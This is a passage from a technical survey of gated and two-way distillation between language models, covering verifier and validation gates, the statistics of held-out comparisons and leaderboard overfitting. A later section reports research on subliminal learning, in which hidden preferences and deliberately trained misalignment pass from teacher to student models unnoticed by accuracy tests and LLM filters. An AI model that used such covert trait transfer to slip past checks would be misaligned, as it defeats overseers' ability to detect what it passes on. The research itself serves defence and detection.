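| Chemistry (materials) | 56.3 | 70.9 | 62.0 | 71.3 |
| Materials (chemistry) | 65.1 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Physics (chemistry) | 51.6 | 51.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| Chemistry (physics) | 56.3 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 70.2 |

Self-distillation without a tutor lowered the home score in three of the six cases. Reinforcement learning without a tutor raised every score in both subjects, so such improvement doesn't by itself show that tutoring works. OPCoD scored higher than reinforcement learning every time, though twice by only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

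### How much the OPCoD gate contributes

To check that the gate blocks the right tutors, Byeon and colleagues had the starting models criticise each other's answers and counted how often a student changed a correct answer to a wrong one after reading the critique. This happened to 2.77% of correct answers when the tutor passed the gate and 6.53% when it failed. On questions that the student got wrong in seven of eight attempts, the figures were 13.79% and 21.88%. Tutors that failed the gate did more harm even in their own stronger subject, where students changed 5.12% of correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 3.56% for tutors that passed.

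These rates measure only how often a tutor spoils a right answer. A tutor that spoils 7% of them may still be worth having if it corrects more of the wrong ones. In one of the paper's examples, the physics student got a heat capacity question wrong because it counted a molecule's vibration the same way as its rotation. The chemistry student, which was weaker in physics, pointed out the error, and the physics student then answered correctly. The failing tutors may also have had a student that was easier to mislead. By the published scores, both taught the chemistry student, while the passing tutors taught the other two.

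Byeon and colleagues compared the gate with alternatives only on the physics–chemistry pair. When both models always taught, both improved in both subjects, but less than with the gate. The physics student got worse at physics when neither model taught, and also when a failing tutor could teach only its stronger subject.

The result for teaching only the stronger subject is hard to interpret. The chemistry student passes the gate by the published scores, so in the first of the two rounds the physics student should have received the same critiques under this rule as under the full gate. The difference in its final score must come from the second round or from chance.

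The main results contain a similar puzzle. The chemistry student may have trained without any critiques, because its tutors' shortfalls were above 0.2 at the start and their final scores still give shortfalls of 0.24 in both pairs. Yet it finished 2.4 points higher in physics and 4.0 points higher in materials science than with self-distillation alone. If it received no critiques, those gains must have another cause, and gains of that size elsewhere in the results may have one too.

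### Testing the teacher on each question

A score for a whole subject can't show which questions a teacher gets wrong. The AllSpark team (2026), in *Verify Before You Distill*, therefore tests the teacher on every training question. Teaching runs in one direction only, from a frozen teacher:

1. The student writes four answers to the question, while the teacher writes three of its own.
2. A verifier checks all the answers.
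3. If at least two of the teacher's answers are right, the student learns from the teacher's token scores. Otherwise it learns from the verifier's results on its own answers, through reinforcement learning.

In the reinforcement learning step, the signal for each answer is its reward minus the average reward of the four answers. If only one answer is right, it gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25. If all four rewards are equal, there is no signal, as in on-policy reverse distillation.

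Using the teacher's confidence would take less compute than running trials, and it worked reasonably well for choosing between image classifiers. AllSpark tested how well confidence separates questions that a language model answers reliably, meaning at least seven times in ten, from the rest. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen reliable question has higher confidence than a randomly chosen unreliable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence scored 0.73 on mathematics and 0.51 on code. On questions where the teacher usually failed, its most confident answer was wrong 61% of the time in mathematics and 84% of the time in code. These error rates are high partly because the questions were selected for being hard, but they show that high confidence gave little protection against wrong answers.

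Three trials are still a rough test. A teacher that gets a question right 30% of the time has a 22% chance of passing, and one that gets it right 80% of the time has a 10% chance of failing.

The AllSpark team trained students with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters. The teachers were copies of the same starting models that had specialised in one domain through reinforcement learning. The gate improved on ungated distillation in all six settings, by the following number of points:

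| Domain | 4-billion student | 35-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| Code | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Following instructions | 1.65 | 0.55 |

The clearest case was the larger student on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The student scored 60.0 before training, 60.2 after ungated distillation and 64.0 after gated distillation. Its teacher scored 62.7.

The gated students also had reinforcement learning on the rejected questions, which could explain the gains without any benefit from withholding the teacher. The researchers therefore ran a version that skipped those questions. The table gives average scores for students trained on mathematics alone and on all three domains together:

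| Training | Mathematics, 4 billion | Mathematics, 35 billion | All domains, 4 billion | All domains, 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62.20 | 71.60 | 53.40 | 60.99 |
| Gate, skip rejected questions | 63.52 | 71.67 | 54.97 | 61.78 |
| Gate, reinforcement learning on rejected questions | 64.67 | 72.27 | 54.54 | 61.94 |

In mathematics, withholding the teacher accounts for about half of the smaller student's gain and almost none of the larger student's. Across all three domains combined, it accounts for most or all of the gain.

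The gate can also be too strict. The smaller student did best on all three mathematics tests when the gate required the teacher to answer a question correctly in three of five trials. On problems from HMMT, an American mathematics tournament, it scored 58.0, compared with 54.3 without a gate. Requiring five correct answers reduced the score to 52.0 because the gate discarded too much useful teaching. Requiring only one or two still beat ungated distillation on two of the three tests, but by smaller margins.

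The trials add little training time because the teacher's processors are otherwise idle while the student generates text. In a comparison on code with the larger student, each training step took 5.9% longer. But the method needs a verifier, and it never compares the teacher with the student, so a teacher that is right 70% of the time usually passes even if the student is right 95% of the time.

### Testing the student's answer

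Another gate uses the verifier's results on the student's answers, without testing the teacher. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways ungated distillation can go wrong. Training pulls the student away from correct solutions that the teacher would hardly ever write, and it does nothing to discourage wrong solutions that the teacher is also likely to write.

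Their gate compares the probability of the whole answer under each model, and checks whether the answer's reward is above the average for the student's answers to that question:

| Reward of the student's answer | More probable under the teacher | Less probable under the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | Distil | Skip |
| Average or below | Skip | Distil |

The student thus learns from the teacher only when the teacher's scores and the verifier agree. However, the rule as written fails when all the student's answers to a question are right. None is then above average, so the gate treats them all as failures and distils the ones less probable under the teacher. This is the first of the two problems the gate was meant to prevent.

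Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter teacher. When answers were short, the student averaged 46.9 over six benchmarks with the gate and 44.0 without it. When answers could be up to about 8,000 tokens long, it averaged 53.7 with the gate and 50.9 without it. The gate admitted about 90% of the tokens at the start of training and 70% by the end. Distillation made the student worse at following instructions, and the gate reduced this loss but did not prevent it. On the short-answer test, the instruction-following score fell from 52.1 to 48.6 with the gate and to 46.3 without it.

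The AllSpark team also tested this method. With the smaller student, it averaged 56.3, compared with 54.6 for ungated distillation. With the larger student, it averaged 62.1, slightly below the 62.4 for ungated distillation. The team's own gate averaged 56.7 with the smaller student and 63.5 with the larger one.

*ARISE-RL* (2026) uses a related gate that tracks the measured benefit of a coach's guidance during training and turns off distillation where that benefit falls too low.

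Verifiers can also make a weaker model's help usable. In *Woodpecker Distillation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a weak model inserts short hints into a stronger model's unfinished solutions, and a verifier labels each hint helpful or harmful by checking whether the finished solution is right. The strong model trains towards the predictions that follow helpful hints and away from those that follow harmful ones. Its average mathematics score rose from 53.4 to 54.8, although the weak model scored only 36.8. When the researchers kept only the helpful hints, as a simple gate would, the average fell to 22.1. They suggest that without the harmful hints for comparison, training exaggerated accidental features of the helpful ones.

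### Agreement in place of a verifier

Many questions have no verifier, so *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) uses agreement between a model's own answers instead. The same model acts as tutor and student, but only the tutor sees a document that helps with the question. The tutor writes eight solutions. If at least four reach the same final answer, the student trains mainly on those solutions. Otherwise, it skips the question.

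Stein and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 551 questions. Its accuracy on 50 held-out questions, answered without the document, rose from 46% to 62% with the gate and to 54% without it, a difference of only four questions. On four public mathematics benchmarks, using the most common of eight answers, it scored 35.4% with the gate, 31.1% without it and 20.2% before training. When each model gave one answer, choosing the most probable token at each step, the model trained with the gate scored 40.0% and one trained on all the tutor's solutions without a gate scored 40.3%. The gate apparently made the student more consistent without making its single best answer more accurate.

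Even the ungated runs used filtered data. When building the dataset, the researchers dropped every question on which fewer than five of eight answers agreed. The experiment therefore can't show how much damage ungated training would do on questions where the tutor's confidence is usually low.

Agreement fails as a check when the tutor keeps making the same mistake. Suppose it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. The wrong answer gets at least four of eight votes with probability 0.83, and the right one with probability 0.06. Training on the winning solutions then reinforces the mistake, as wrong pseudo-labels do in self-training.

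Stein and colleagues say their gate fails mainly because of confident but wrong agreement. They suspect this caused the benchmark average to drop from 35.4% to 29.8% when the model wrote its own training questions, which may have been harder or less familiar. Adding what they call an oracle loss raised the best result in that setting to 38.3%, and they suggest that it corrected the wrong agreements. But the oracle loss rewards solutions that match the same majority answer, whether or not that answer is right, so the improvement must have some other cause.

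### Two-way teaching with other gates, or none

OPCoD is unusual in using held-out scores to control two-way teaching. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compares three other arrangements, using two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on the same mathematics problems. In the least restricted arrangement, each model also trained on all the other's answers, right and wrong, with their rewards. This sometimes helped the stronger model but hurt the weaker one, and average accuracy fell. Xie and Du's argument suggests that the stronger model would be harmed first. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to unstable training, which occurs because the stronger model's answers were very unlikely under the weaker model.

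In the best arrangement, a model received one correct answer from its partner, and only when it had failed every attempt at a problem its partner had solved. Either model can teach under this rule, whatever its overall score. In the third arrangement, which had no gate, the models shared only their rewards, which changed how each graded its own answers. Both models did at least as well as when training alone for most of the run.

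Mishra and colleagues use a similar rule in CORE. A model that fails a problem may get a hint from a partner's correct solution, and it earns a bonus if it then succeeds. Two small models together solved 99.54% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if either model got it right. That figure can rise without either model passing the other's best score, so it doesn't show how much each model learned.

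*Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* distils its two branches into each other without testing who should teach. In the main experiment, one branch of a 4-billion-parameter model specialises in text problems and the other in problems with images. Each branch answers questions from the other's speciality, and the specialist scores the tokens. At the end, the researchers merge the two branches into one model:

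| Method | Average over 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.74 |
| Reinforcement learning on mixed questions | 55.60 |
| Finished text specialist teaches image specialist | 56.29 |
| Two-way teaching, image branch doesn't teach | 57.04 |
| Two-way teaching, text branch doesn't teach | 57.02 |
| Full two-way teaching | 57.71 |

Removing either direction of teaching lowered performance by about 0.7 points. The method has no validation gate, but assigning each branch its own subject partly serves as one, because a branch never teaches a subject it hasn't specialised in. Subject-by-subject teaching did badly in OPCoD's test, so this rule alone is unlikely to explain the method's success.

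The researchers attribute this result to keeping the branches similar. In a preliminary experiment with a fixed teacher, students gained more when their ten most probable tokens overlapped more with the teacher's (correlation 0.89). Under two-way teaching, the overlap between the branches stayed above 0.90, whereas specialists trained separately grew steadily less similar. A validation score doesn't measure this similarity, so a teacher can easily pass a gate and still be too different from the student to teach it well.

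*TeachBack* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trains in both directions without filtering out wrong answers, but its teacher and student are the same model with different prompts. Only the teacher's prompt includes part of a reference solution. The model learns to prefer the teacher's solutions when given only the problem, and the student's when also given the reference. The second preference is meant to keep the teacher's reasoning close to what the student could produce by itself. Average mathematics scores rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points across three model sizes. Ji and colleagues warn that preferring the student's solutions can reinforce its errors. The reference solution limits that risk, but two separate models without one could not rely on that protection.

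## What a held-out score can get wrong

A validation gate compares two models on a limited number of held-out examples, so the worse model will sometimes score higher by luck. An engineer can calculate how often this happens and reduce it by testing on more examples. More examples don't help if the test measures the wrong thing or has unreliable labels.

### How often luck picks the wrong teacher

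When both models answer the same examples, those that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. Let $d$ be the share of examples that exactly one model gets right, and let $g$ be the true difference in accuracy. Each example contributes 1 if only the better model is right, −1 if only the worse one is right, and 0 otherwise. These contributions average $g$ and their squares average $d$, so their variance is $d-g^2$. Over $n$ examples, the measured difference has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

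$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}}$$

If the measured difference is roughly normal and a coin toss breaks ties, the gate picks the wrong model this often:

| True gap | Exactly one model right | Held-out examples | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 15% | 200 | 23% |
| 2 points | 15% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 2 points | 15% | 2,000 | 1% |
| 2 points | 5% | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 points | 15% | 1,000 | 34% |

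Models that rarely disagree are easier to rank, but they can learn less from each other. When their scores differ by two points, the worse model's complementary knowledge is 6.5% if $d$ is 15%, but 1.5% if $d$ is 5%.

A comparison of two models is more reliable when both answer the same examples. If models with accuracies of 80% and 78% each answered a different set of 1,000 examples, the worse one would score higher 14% of the time. Sampling many answers to each question from a language model, as OPCoD does, reduces the random variation from the answers but not from the choice of questions.

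Choosing the worse of two nearly equal models usually does little harm, but a training loop may involve many choices. If it makes 20 independent decisions, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake is 64%. Decisions that reuse the same held-out examples aren't independent, however. If the worse model happens to score higher on those examples, the gate may make the same mistake in every round.

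Requiring a margin makes mistakes rarer. Suppose a model may teach only if it scores at least two points higher than its student. With a true gap of two points, 1,000 examples and $d$ at 15%, the worse model gets to teach about once in 2,000 decisions instead of once in 20. But the better model now teaches only half the time, and otherwise neither teaches. If the true gap is four points, the better model teaches 95% of the time. The margin therefore mainly prevents teaching between models of similar accuracy, such as the two copies of WRN-28-10 that both gained from deep mutual learning. Zhang, Sun and colleagues' knowledge graph method instead used a margin to admit slightly worse teachers.

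### Testing on the same examples again and again

These calculations assume that the held-out examples had no influence on the models. That stops being true after the gate's first decision, which affects what each model learns next.

Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem. On Kaggle, participants submit predictions, see their scores on a public leaderboard and use them to improve their next submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a participant could raise a score without learning anything about the task. For questions with two possible answers, the participant submits random lists of answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. With 4,000 held-out labels and 400 random lists, the kept lists average about 50.6%, and their majority vote scores about 57%. On new questions, the vote would still score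 50%.

This attack uses only whether each list scored above one half, so even a gate that reports just pass or fail can leak information about its labels. Ordinary training isn't designed to exploit a test in this way. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition with 3,600 public labels and found little overfitting.

Their remedy, the Ladder, registers a new result only if it beats the best registered one by more than a set step. Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best registered error is 20%. If a new model's error is 19.4%, the leaderboard still shows 20%. If the next model's error is 18.7%, the leaderboard shows 19%, the new error rounded to the nearest step. Failed attempts leave the leaderboard unchanged, and steps of one point allow only about 100 successes, so participants learn little about the held-out labels.

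Let $k$ be the number of tests. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack creates an error that grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable step, the Ladder's error is very likely to be at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

however the participant chooses the submissions. For 1,000 tests on 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, these errors are 0.32 and 0.12. Running four times as many tests would double the first but increase the second by only about 3%.

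Because of the cube root, halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many examples. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples also has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses. A randomised version in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces the error to order $1/n^{0.4}$, so halving it takes between five and six times as many examples.

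Blum and Hardt also designed a version that automatically sets the step to the standard error of the difference in score between the new model and the best one so far. With 1,000 examples and $d$ at 15%, the step is about 1.2 points. They describe this as a heuristic. A model no better than the current best would still pass a single test roughly 15% of the time.

The Ladder suits an acceptance gate better than a gate between two models, because it tracks the best score so far rather than the models' current scores. But an acceptance gate discards a candidate that fails, whereas a competition participant can keep a failed model and build on it. If each round of training truly improves the model by half a point and the Ladder's step is 1.2 points, the gate will reject about seven in ten candidates and lose their improvements. Training for longer between tests would reduce this loss.

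Xie and Du's gate uses held-out images to decide which learner may teach. The same images also supply the groups that the teacher compares, train the network designs, and determine which learner to keep at the end. The gate tests the teaching weights, which learn only from the training images, but the designs have already adapted to the held-out ones. A learner may therefore win the comparison partly because its design happens to fit those images. Xie and Du criticise learned peer weights for a more severe form of this overfitting. It doesn't bias their published errors, which come from separate test images. They could avoid the overlap by dividing the 25,000 held-out images between the gate and the designs, but the comparison would then be noisier.

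### A better average can hide a worse subgroup

Even an exact overall score may favour the wrong teacher for some kinds of example. Here is an invented case:

| | Share of held-out examples | Model A's accuracy | Model B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 90% | 92% | 88% |
| Rare cases | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| All cases | 100% | 86.8% | 86.2% |

A gate on overall accuracy lets model A teach model B about everything, including the rare cases, where B is much better. If rare cases made up half of the examples in deployment, A would score 66% and B 79%.

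Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, cite earlier findings that distillation often improves a student's average accuracy at the expense of rare classes, and that students can amplify their teachers' errors on small groups. They consider three training objectives: average accuracy over all examples, average accuracy over classes, and accuracy on the worst class. Any of these could also serve as the gate's score. If the common and rare cases in the table are two classes, A has the higher average over examples, but B has the higher average over classes (79% to 66%) and the higher worst-class accuracy (70% to 40%). Wang and colleagues tried all nine combinations of these objectives for teacher and student, and found that their methods could produce students with better worst-class accuracy than the teachers.

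Testing each group separately makes luck matter more again, because each test uses fewer examples. If there are only 100 rare examples, the true gap is two points and $d$ is 15%, the gate would pick the wrong model 30% of the time. The table's 30-point gap would usually be obvious even in a group that small, if the engineer knew to check that group.

### Traits that an accuracy test doesn't measure

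A teacher can also pass on traits unrelated to the task. In 2025, Alex Cloud and his collaborators reported that a language model can acquire another model's preferences by training on that model's output, even when the output seems unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format. They then trained a student, a copy of the same base model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and asked it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. When the teacher's favourite was the wolf, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves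 rose from 8.9% before training to as much as 50.4% after it. The highest share came when training and testing both used the model's standard introductory instruction.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the effect to a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activations that changes its behaviour when added to them. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Traits that a steering vector couldn't induce directly generally didn't transfer either.

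More harmful traits can spread in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B to give misaligned answers, meaning unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful ones, in medicine or sport. These copies then taught the original model on other material. The original model gave misaligned but coherent answers to 6.7% of test questions before this training, and the teachers gave them to 83.3%. The table shows the students' rates afterwards:

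| Training method | Varied harmless prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full distribution | 71.5% | 31.8% |

In another test, the student matched the teacher's probabilities on the mathematics dataset's own correct solutions, and its misalignment rate was still 21.8%, so checking that every answer was right would not have stopped the transfer. When another language model filtered out misaligned answers during on-policy distillation on the varied prompts, the students still became as misaligned as they did without the filter.

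None of these experiments included a validation gate, but they imply that a gate based on accuracy would admit such a teacher. A model that gives dangerous medical advice may still be the best at mathematics, and a mathematics test measures only mathematics. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) also support this inference in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They found that animal preferences could pass through every kind of task they tried, including news summaries and lists of names, though not every animal passed through every task. They could then remove a preference from a student's weights with almost no effect on the student's task score, which suggests that the score would not reveal the preference.

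Adding a test for one suspected trait may not be enough. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared how much students' preferences rose for 30 options in each category, such as colours or animals. In 678 of 900 cases, some other option gained more than the one the teacher favoured. A teacher that favoured emerald, for example, could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

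Egan and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. It fine-tunes copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher, then looks for a weight change that is consistent across all the copies. Exaggerating that change made the model mention the teacher's preferred animal in answers to unrelated questions, which shows an engineer what to look for. Egan and colleagues tested the method only on Qwen2.5-7B and only with animal preferences.

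Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. The 50.4% figure for wolves fell to 12.9% when the test left out the standard introductory instruction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer without LoRA, but in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M.

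Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need to share a base model. They trained Pythia students on number lists and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student whose teacher had no preference:

| What the base models shared | Students above every comparison | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
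| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A preference can therefore pass from teacher to student without a shared base model, but sharing one makes a large difference when students train on numbers. In on-policy distillation over the whole vocabulary, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is partly because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for animal names even when the text mentions no animals. In a related test, removing those names from the loss greatly reduced transfer.

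Pythia-160M, the smallest model, passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little when any of them taught it. A gate that stopped the small model from teaching because of its low score would have blocked this transfer only by accident, without detecting the preference.

### When there are no reliable labels

When people can't reliably judge the answers to a question, a validation gate has no trustworthy reference to test against, so engineers have to rely on a substitute, such as another model's judgement. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalization simulate this situation.

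Random mistakes by the judge make the test less sensitive. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the judge picks the wrong one 20% of the time, regardless of what the models answered. A true gap of two points then shows up as 1.2 points on average. With 1,000 examples and $d$ at 15%, the gate picks the wrong teacher 16% of the time instead of 5%. Getting back to 5% would take about 2,800 examples.

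Mistakes that the judge shares with one of the models are worse. In the same example, only the better model is right on 8.5% of the questions, and only the worse one is right on 6.5%. If the judge's only mistakes are siding with the worse model on some questions that only the better model got right, the ranking reverses once those mistakes exceed 1% of all questions. A larger test would then make the gate more likely to choose the wrong teacher.

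In *Great Models Think Alike*, Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher ratings to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. More capable models also make more similar mistakes, so using a stronger judge may not remove this bias.

A teacher can't be used to test its own labels, because its predictions always match them. Teacher-made labels can still help with other decisions, and in their work on rare classes, Wang and colleagues used them on held-out data to choose which classes a student should focus on. They note that true labels cost more but may protect the student from the teacher's mistakes.

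Measuring agreement between answers doesn't require a judge, but it can't distinguish a shared mistake from a shared correct answer. Stein and colleagues' gate failed mainly for this reason. Comparing two models' answers without labels does at least limit how much their accuracies can differ. If the models give different answers to only 3% of the questions, their accuracies can't differ by more than three percentage points.

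An engineer could also test the models on easier questions that people can mark, and assume that the model that does better on them will also do better on hard ones. The evidence for this assumption is mixed at best. In Lu and Liu's pretraining experiments, changing the test text could reverse the conclusion about a smaller teacher, but the texts differed in subject and style rather than difficulty, so this evidence is only indirect. Easy questions also do little to distinguish good models. Two models that both score about 99% may disagree on only 14 questions in 1,000, too few to rank them reliably.

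When experts can mark some of the hard questions, they need to mark only those on which the models disagree. If both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so marking the question can't change which one is ahead. If the models disagree on 15% of 1,000 questions, the experts have to mark 150. When there are more than two possible answers, these may include questions that both models got wrong in different ways. Marking only the disagreements takes experts much less time, but it doesn't help with questions they can't answer.
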